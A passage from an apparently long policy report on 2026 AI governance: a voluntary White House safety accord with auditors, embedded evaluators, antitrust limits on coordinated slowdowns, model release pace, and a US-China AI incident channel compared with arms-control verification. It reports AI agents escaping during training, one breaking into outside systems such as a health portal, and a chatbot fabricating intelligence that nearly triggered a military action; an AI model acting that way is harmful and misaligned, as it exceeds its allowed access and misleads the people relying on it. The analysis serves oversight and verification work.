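| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems |

The accord's first layer covers training as well as released models, so it applies to that summer's escapes. Some of them may fall outside the EU's AI Act because of its research exemption. Anthropic had reported four escapes of its own by then.

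Banks and listed companies have similar layers, which can fail when an auditor has a lot to lose by upsetting its client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted what auditors could sell to the companies they audit and set up a body to inspect the auditors. The AI accord includes auditors and board committees, but no body to inspect the auditors. An independent committee may also have limited power at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

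The accord sets no limit on the pace of development and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. Under its four layers, the auditors' findings go to the board, which does not have to make them public. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

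The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, and that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation is a reason to want someone other than the White House to judge whether the companies keep their word, though it doesn't prove that the money bought lighter rules.

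Two months later, on December 3, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they know the minimum they are supposed to check. That matters little if they spend January learning how the companies operate, but an audit finished before the standards exist could only measure a company against its own rules.

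### Objections from companies and officials

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. Zuckerberg could still sign the accord without contradicting himself, because it doesn't slow anyone down. Meta also has a commercial reason to oppose a coordinated slowdown. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If everyone slowed down equally, Meta would stay behind those companies for longer, so it would be much better off if only they slowed down.

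Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, has some force. Amodei promised that developers would not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing, and a rule that preserves everyone's position suits a company near the top. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and its prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Basu.

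Sacks's charge is less convincing when applied to the details of Amodei's proposal. Amodei wants to keep liability and leave states free to pass stricter laws, and a company seeking protection would not normally ask for either. A limit that applied only at the frontier would disadvantage the leaders by letting smaller companies catch up. The charge would be stronger if the law set the same growth rate for everyone or required audits that only the richest companies could afford. Whatever Anthropic's motives are, officials can test the charge by looking at who would bear the burden of a particular bill.

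The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, objects instead that a domestic slowdown is too little. The size of the American lead is one reason to take this objection seriously. If the lead is about six months, a one-year delay, the shorter of the two Amodei hopes for, would erase it even if half of China's progress came from copying.

Amodei answers that the United States can also slow China down, and Mowshowitz accepts this. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. That is hard to combine with his third step, because China has little reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. Trump also showed little interest in that step. He rejected calls to work with China on AI safety just after a summit with Xi Jinping, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported, even though the two governments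 had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging". American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their customers would have worse products to choose from, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. Customers who won a lawsuit could collect three times their losses.

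Good intentions might not make an agreement to slow down legal. A society of American engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978. It held that the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that anyone who thinks otherwise about a particular industry should take the argument to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition makes them careless would be making much the same argument.

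The courts have reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned companies slowing down a technology that would have protected the public. An AI agreement could do the same if, for example, the companies also agreed not to outdo each other on safeguards.

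A lot of useful cooperation still carries fairly little antitrust risk. Companies can usually share information about vulnerabilities, write voluntary safety standards and lobby for a law together. The regular meetings in the accord are probably fairly safe too, as long as nobody discusses release dates. If the companies go further, Trump's signature does not protect them, because a president cannot exempt companies from antitrust law just by approving their agreement.

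Congress has already provided one legal route for AI companies to coordinate. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An AI agreement under the act would need the president's support, and it would not protect anyone from European competition law.

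Antitrust law is a poor excuse for doing nothing, though, because it restricts agreements between companies and still lets any company delay its own model for its own reasons. It can explain why the four executives did not announce a joint schedule on September 12, but not why none of them had to slow down alone.

### What "employee-like access" requires

Amodei begins his case for embedded evaluators with an admission about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as a concession that a long report may be incomplete. An evaluator with a desk, a badge and a company laptop could see what the company left out of its reports.

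By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that the White House accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". That overstates the accord, because an auditor could satisfy its third layer by visiting once a year, reading documents the company had prepared and reporting to the board. The people Amodei described in September would be at the company all the time, look at how models are trained and report incidents.

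OpenAI made its own agreements in November. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has minimum conditions for outside evaluations that are a reasonable standard for both companies. They cover independence, access and transparency. Roughly, a company should not be able to buy or edit the result, evaluators need enough access to support their conclusions, and readers should be able to learn the terms on which the evaluators worked.

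Employee-like access goes a long way towards meeting the second condition, and it is better than the single capped connection that some testers told Axios they had to share. But it does not make evaluators more independent or transparent. Employees see a great deal and usually may not publish any of it. If evaluators sign the same confidentiality agreements, they will know more than any outsider has before, but they will be able to tell the public less than an ordinary tester could.

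Independence depends partly on money. METR has refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Independence also depends on who can end the arrangement. Lawrence Chan has remarked that testers have to stay on a company's good side, and this applies just as much to someone whose badge the company can cancel. The third of Amodei's legislative principles could fix this by making access a legal duty, which is a good reason to judge the voluntary version as a trial.

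Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since American regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners' record is mixed. About 65 examiners from one regulator were working at JPMorgan in 2012 when its traders in London lost about $6 billion, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from them. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors found many of the problems, but the bank still had 31 open findings against it when it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded that its own staff had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems.

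Both failures could happen at an AI company. An OpenAI team saw some of its agents' warning signs in May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so an evaluator with access to the same logs might have seen them too. The evaluator would then have needed to understand what the signs meant, which the company's own leaders did not, and to reach someone who could stop the tests. Bank examiners can call on a regulator with legal powers, but a private evaluator in the United States can mainly appeal to the company's managers or, if the contract permits it, to the public.

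### Has anyone slowed down?

The companies kept releasing models after the call. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. By early December, a public safety tracker run by the start-up Gray Swan included Google's Gemini 4 Neon and xAI's Grok 4.7.

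The updates were substantial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent can complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, so the top score rose about sixteenfold in about a year, though two scores are not enough to show whether progress slowed after September.

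Release dates are weak evidence of whether companies slowed down. Companies had probably done much of the work on November's models before Amodei published his essay. A moderate slowdown would also be hard to see. If a company that normally released a model every eight weeks cut its pace by a quarter, the gap would grow to less than eleven weeks, which is within the ordinary variation. A company can also delay a release without slowing its internal research.

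Figures on automated research are closer to what Amodei was worried about, and they suggest acceleration. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Completing more tasks does not necessarily mean faster progress overall. But OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company trying to slow recursive self-improvement would presumably not set that target without also saying what would make it wait.

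OpenAI showed some signs of restraint. It paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and restricted internal work on Astra in August. Altman also said OpenAI would put off its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the pause and the restrictions came before the September call and responded to specific dangers, and a version of Astra was on sale by mid-November. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make its AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

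A slowdown could still have begun in October without yet affecting a release. The best test would be to track how much computing power each company gives to automated AI research each month, and how long finished models wait for safety work before staff may use them. The companies already have these numbers, and their new evaluators could publish totals without revealing how any model works.

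## The US-China channel on AI incidents and the problem of checking compliance

A few days before Trump signed the accord with the companies, he and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel through which each government would tell the other about AI incidents. This was much less than the coordination with China that Amodei wanted.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on September 20, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed there to set up an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry would not confirm this when a reporter asked on September 24. Before meeting Xi that day, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too,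 as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Both governments published their accounts on September 26. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) has the same contents but uses "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither account of the AI channel defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

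*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person close to the Chinese side as saying that the negotiators ran out of time and left those details for November. It suggests a sensible agenda: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what happens if a government doesn't report an incident.

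There is little public sign of progress on that agenda. On November 11 Bessent was still saying that the two governments were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). Five days later the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day he told the wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might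 constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### What the channel could do

The channel would be most useful if an AI agent escaped. Suppose in June OpenAI's agent had got into a Chinese ministry's server instead of an Australian health portal. Chinese investigators would have found an intruder working from American computers, and they might reasonably have suspected the US government. A quick message could prevent retaliation if it named the company, listed the addresses the agent was using and explained how to shut it out. But a government that had ordered a real attack might send the same message, so the warning would have to include evidence, such as logs that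 the investigators could compare with their own.

The US government can only share incidents it knows about, though, and no general federal law requires AI companies to report them. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, even though the two countries are allies. China may be better prepared, because since November 2025 its rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours at most. Those rules might not cover an AI model that misbehaves without breaching anyone's security.

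The governments also need a sensible threshold for reporting incidents. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). That is about ten a day, and officials who received that many warnings would soon stop reading them. Huxiu adds that the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security.

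Huxiu traces the channel to a near miss in the spring, which CNN reported on September 18. During the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu links the story to the agreement only by its timing, and neither government has linked the two.

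The analyst who checked the report helped in that case, but a hotline probably would not have. American officers who believed the report would not have called Beijing, because a call would have warned the ship and they would have expected a denial whether or not the report was true.

Hotlines also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing refused, although the two defence ministries had had a direct line since 2008. A government may refuse a call to show anger, or because nobody wants to speak before the leader has decided what to say. Regular meetings between the officials who would handle an AI incident might make a refusal less likely.

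### The nuclear statement and the Manchester Compact

Xi's remark in Shenzhen about human control resembles an earlier, narrower promise. In Lima in November 2024, he and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine, so the promise was easy to make. Compliance is almost impossible to check, because nuclear command systems are among the most secret systems a state has. The promise also permits many other uses of AI, including warning leaders that an attack has begun and drawing up their options.

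The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a broader promise from more countries. In a speech on November 30, 2026, published by his office, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will seek support for it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China and the European Union. But it works by consensus, and Trump had said less than two weeks earlier that he would oppose global rules. China might find a G20 compact easier to accept than a purely Western one. However, its Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to be the main forum, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Britain's record is mixed, since an earlier British government joined the United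 States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI in February 2025.

The compact's provisions on disclosure and independent checks go further than the nuclear statement. How much they would achieve depends on who does the checking and what they are allowed to see. A G20 text could satisfy everyone by leaving both questions open.

### From a hotline to limits on development

A transparency agreement can ask for very little or a great deal. The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest.

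| Agreement | What each side reveals | What it requires | State of US-China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Only what it chooses to say | Officials who answer and have authority to act | Agreed in September 2026, still under construction in November |
| Incident notification | That something went wrong, when, and which systems it affected | A shared definition, a deadline, and companies that report to their own government | Suggested for the November dialogue |
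| Shared test methods | Which dangers it looks for and how | Technical staff, and care with test material that would itself help an attacker | No agreement |
| Declarations of large training runs | Who is training a model and with how much computing power | A threshold, a common way to measure, and laws that bind companies | No agreement |
| Inspection | Facts about data centres, and perhaps more than intended | Access, and equipment that both sides trust | No agreement |
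| Limits on development | All of the above, and what it has given up | A way to find secret sites, and a response to cheating | Private drafts only |

Governments can take these steps in any order. One advantage of incident notification is that the victim can often check it. If an American AI agent enters a Chinese server, China has the server's logs and will know if the United States didn't report it. The other country can't check this way for incidents that stay inside a laboratory.

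Governments can also test a model that is already public without an agreement with the country where it was developed, as Britain and the United States did with China's Kimi K3. Shared testing methods would mainly let each side trust the other's results. They could also support Gilad Abiri's proposal in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires a security assessment before a public launch. But neither government could easily check the tests on a model that the other side kept secret.

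Declarations of training compute reveal more. EU law already requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations, so measuring the compute is feasible. But a rival can learn from a declaration how hard it has to work to keep up, and in some models of racing, that knowledge makes both sides speed up.

### Why two navies kept their agreement

In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Soviet and American crews regularly cut across each other's paths, aimed guns at each other and flew low over each other's decks. Any of these actions could have started a battle between nuclear powers. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to stop them.

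The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by pointing weapons. It called for three to five days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. Naval attachés passed on complaints directly, and officers from both navies met every year to review what had happened. The agreement didn't limit the number of ships or what they carried.

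In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but relations had become much worse by 1985. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea to protest against their sailing through Soviet waters.

Compliance was easy to check because every violation happened in front of the other navy, which could photograph it, so neither side had to open its ships to inspectors. Both sides also wanted to protect their captains' lives, and neither gained much by forcing the other's ships to give way. An AI channel would share some of these advantages when an agent enters someone else's system. The yearly meeting may be the best feature to copy, because it gave the officers who understood the incidents a routine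 way to discuss them without involving their leaders.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but set up no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons such as plague, smallpox and anthrax. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible.

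The programme's secrecy began to fail when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for nearly as long as the treaty had existed, and Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Because the treaty did not provide for inspections, a government that complied with it had no way to correct that impression.

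Governments tried to add inspections. In the 1990s Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits broke down over access to Russian military laboratories and over the secrets of American drug companies. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the whole convention. American officials argued that it would expose defence and commercial secrets and fail to catch cheaters.

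### Why arms control is rare

Those two American objections, that inspection reveals too much and that it reveals too little, are central to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They start by asking why rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons. Two rivals that build equal numbers of weapons end up about as secure as before and a lot poorer, so both should prefer such a deal.

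Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other side is complying. But whatever an inspector sees can also help the inspector's country fight a war, by showing where weapons are, how they work and what they can't do. If trust requires more access than a state can safely give, no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one.

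Suppose we measure inspectors' access on a scale from 0 to 100. The inspecting side needs at least 60 to be confident, and the host can tolerate at most 40, so no treaty can satisfy both. Promises and goodwill don't change these numbers much, but a better instrument might. If a new device gave inspectors the same confidence with access of 30, both sides could accept any level from 30 to 40.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. Saddam Hussein destroyed most of his banned weapons but kept obstructing the UN inspectors who could have confirmed it. He had some reason to obstruct them. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the services that protected him. The inspectors needed information about those services to learn whether they were hiding weapons, but the same information would help anyone who wanted to kill him.

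The theory explains a lot, but perhaps not everything. Governments also reject arms control because they expect to win the race, or because arms manufacturers and generals want the weapons. A government with these motives can use fear of spying as a respectable excuse.

Compliance with an AI agreement looks hard to check. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements are especially difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is spread throughout the economy and armed forces. The same chips can run a chatbot or plan an air campaign, so an inspector checking for one thing would see many unrelated secrets. Spying is also a greater risk than it is with missiles, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model itself and doesn't have to build it.

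### How missile inspectors saw just enough

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that rivals can sometimes get around this problem. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors confirmed how many missiles each side had at the start, watched missiles being destroyed and visited declared sites at short notice. Once inspectors named a site, their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

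For decades the Soviet Union had called on-site inspection a licence to spy. The Americans had been asking for inspections almost anywhere and at any time, but when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection, they became nervous too. Their intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors walking into sensitive plants, so Washington asked for narrower rules. Both sides had met the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections intrusive enough to verify compliance can also expose secrets.

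The hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20, so the factory could have shipped a banned SS-20 in an SS-25 container. The Americans could not examine every SS-25 closely without learning secrets about a weapon the Soviet Union was allowed to keep.

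The solution was to station up to 30 American inspectors at the factory gate day and night, with Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah. The Americans could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and an X-ray machine imaged only the part of the container that would show which of the two types was inside. In March 1990 the two sides quarrelled over how the machine should operate, and several missiles left the factory unscanned before they agreed on procedures. Inspections still continued until 2001, as planned.

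The INF Treaty was unusually easy to check because it banned an entire class of missile. Inspectors didn't have to count thousands of missiles, since finding even one proved cheating. After the inspections ended, Russia developed a new missile that the United States said violated the treaty. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Inspectors at old sites might have missed the new missile anyway, but without them the two governments were left arguing over intelligence that the United States did not want to publish.

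### What inspectors could check in a data centre

An AI agreement would need something like the Votkinsk scanner, equipment that checks one fact and reveals little else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though much of the equipment still needs development. Some of the facts worth checking are much harder to establish than others.

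| Fact | How to check it | What it gives away | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are | Satellite images of buildings, cooling and power lines | Little that a rival cannot already see | Yes |
| Number of chips | Factory records, serial numbers and random visits | Total computing power, which has military value | Yes, with access |
| Power use | Meters, or estimates from cooling equipment | How busy the site is | Yes |
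| Type of workload | Measurements of traffic between chips | Network design and working patterns | Partly |
| Size of a training run | Digital fingerprints and repeated samples of the work | Scale, but not weights if the method works | Prototypes |
| What a model can do | Agreed tests on the developer's machines | Strengths and weaknesses | Yes, if the developer supplies the real model |

Counting chips does not require checking them all. If 1 percent of the chips on a declared list are missing, and an inspector picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

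1 − 0.99^n.

With 300 checks, that is 95 percent, and the figure barely changes whether the site holds 30,000 chips or 300,000. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, which helps inspectors build the list. Outsiders would have more trouble tracing chips made in China than chips China had bought from Nvidia.

Power use is a useful check on secret sites. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, needs around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would need 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and would be hard to hide. But a site with 10,000 would need 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

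Whether a secret site of that size matters depends on what the agreement limits. An H100 does perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so ten thousand of them would take more than nine months to complete a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, but only three days to complete a run of 10^24. Checking compliance with a strict limit therefore requires much more intrusive inspection than checking compliance with a loose one.

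### Training or serving customers?

It is harder to check what chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange updates, while chips that serve customers can work in small groups. An agreement could therefore cap the speed of the connections between groups, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any data.

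For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, one full update is 2 trillion bytes. If the connection between groups carries a billion bytes a second, each update takes 2,000 seconds to send and 100,000 updates take more than six years, which would make training across groups impractical.

The cap is less secure than it seems. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips communicate about 500 times less often. In the example, that cuts communication time from six years to under five days. DiLoCo was far from proven at this scale when it appeared, but a treaty has to keep working through years of such inventions. Developers also now do a good deal of training by having models practise on problems, and chips generating practice answers look much like chips serving customers.

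Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). At random moments, each chip would record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short number that changes completely if the weights change and can't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would later declare what training it had done. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of that training in a secure computing centre to see whether the fingerprints matched, and only the result would leave the centre.

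This check would reveal very little if it worked, but both countries would have to trust the secure centre, where the actual weights and data would be temporarily exposed. Each would worry that the other had bugged it. Identical training runs can produce slightly different numbers on different chips, so exact matching often fails and engineers have to decide how much difference to allow. A dishonest owner could also bypass a chip's recorder, or use chips that were never on the list.

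Some current chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. But designers built that feature to protect customers from a prying cloud company, and a government that owns the data center can open the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected processors and undermine Nvidia's version of the feature. An AI treaty would need tamper-resistant hardware that a hostile state has had a fair chance to attack.

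*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, recommends checking compliance with overlapping methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. The six methods it describes include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, interviews and whistleblower programmes. The paper also warns that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attacks.

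### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for strict limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's V3, whose training used about three times the 10^24 limit.

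Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in only two servers, would have to move to a monitored site. This threshold follows from the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape registration could not do much harm quickly.

That margin shrinks as researchers find more efficient methods. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 64. The same 16 chips could then do in a month what once took them five years.

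Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes dangerous training more efficient or easier to hide. This ban may be the hardest part of the draft to verify. A researcher can test many ideas on a small computer, without the factories and power stations that chips need, and a government that wanted to cheat could call the work something else. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Insiders can expose a secret programme, as Pasechnik did when he defected, but by then the Soviet programme had been running for more than 15 years.

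A pacing agreement would be harder to verify than the draft's outright ban in one respect. INF inspectors needed to find only one missile to prove a violation, but inspectors of a pacing agreement would have to measure how much training each country had done and compare it with an allowance. They would also have to measure automated AI research, which uses the same chips as other computing work. But a country that cheated slightly would gain only slightly, so its rival might accept less certainty about compliance.

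Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The US and Chinese governments could still start developing equipment for checking compliance before they agree on any limit, as American and Soviet seismologists did in the 1980s when they tested ways to detect underground nuclear explosions. They could jointly try to break a chip counter or a network monitor at a data centre that contains nothing secret. Neither government would have to reveal a model or slow its AI development, and both would learn whether inspectors could check compliance without seeing secrets.
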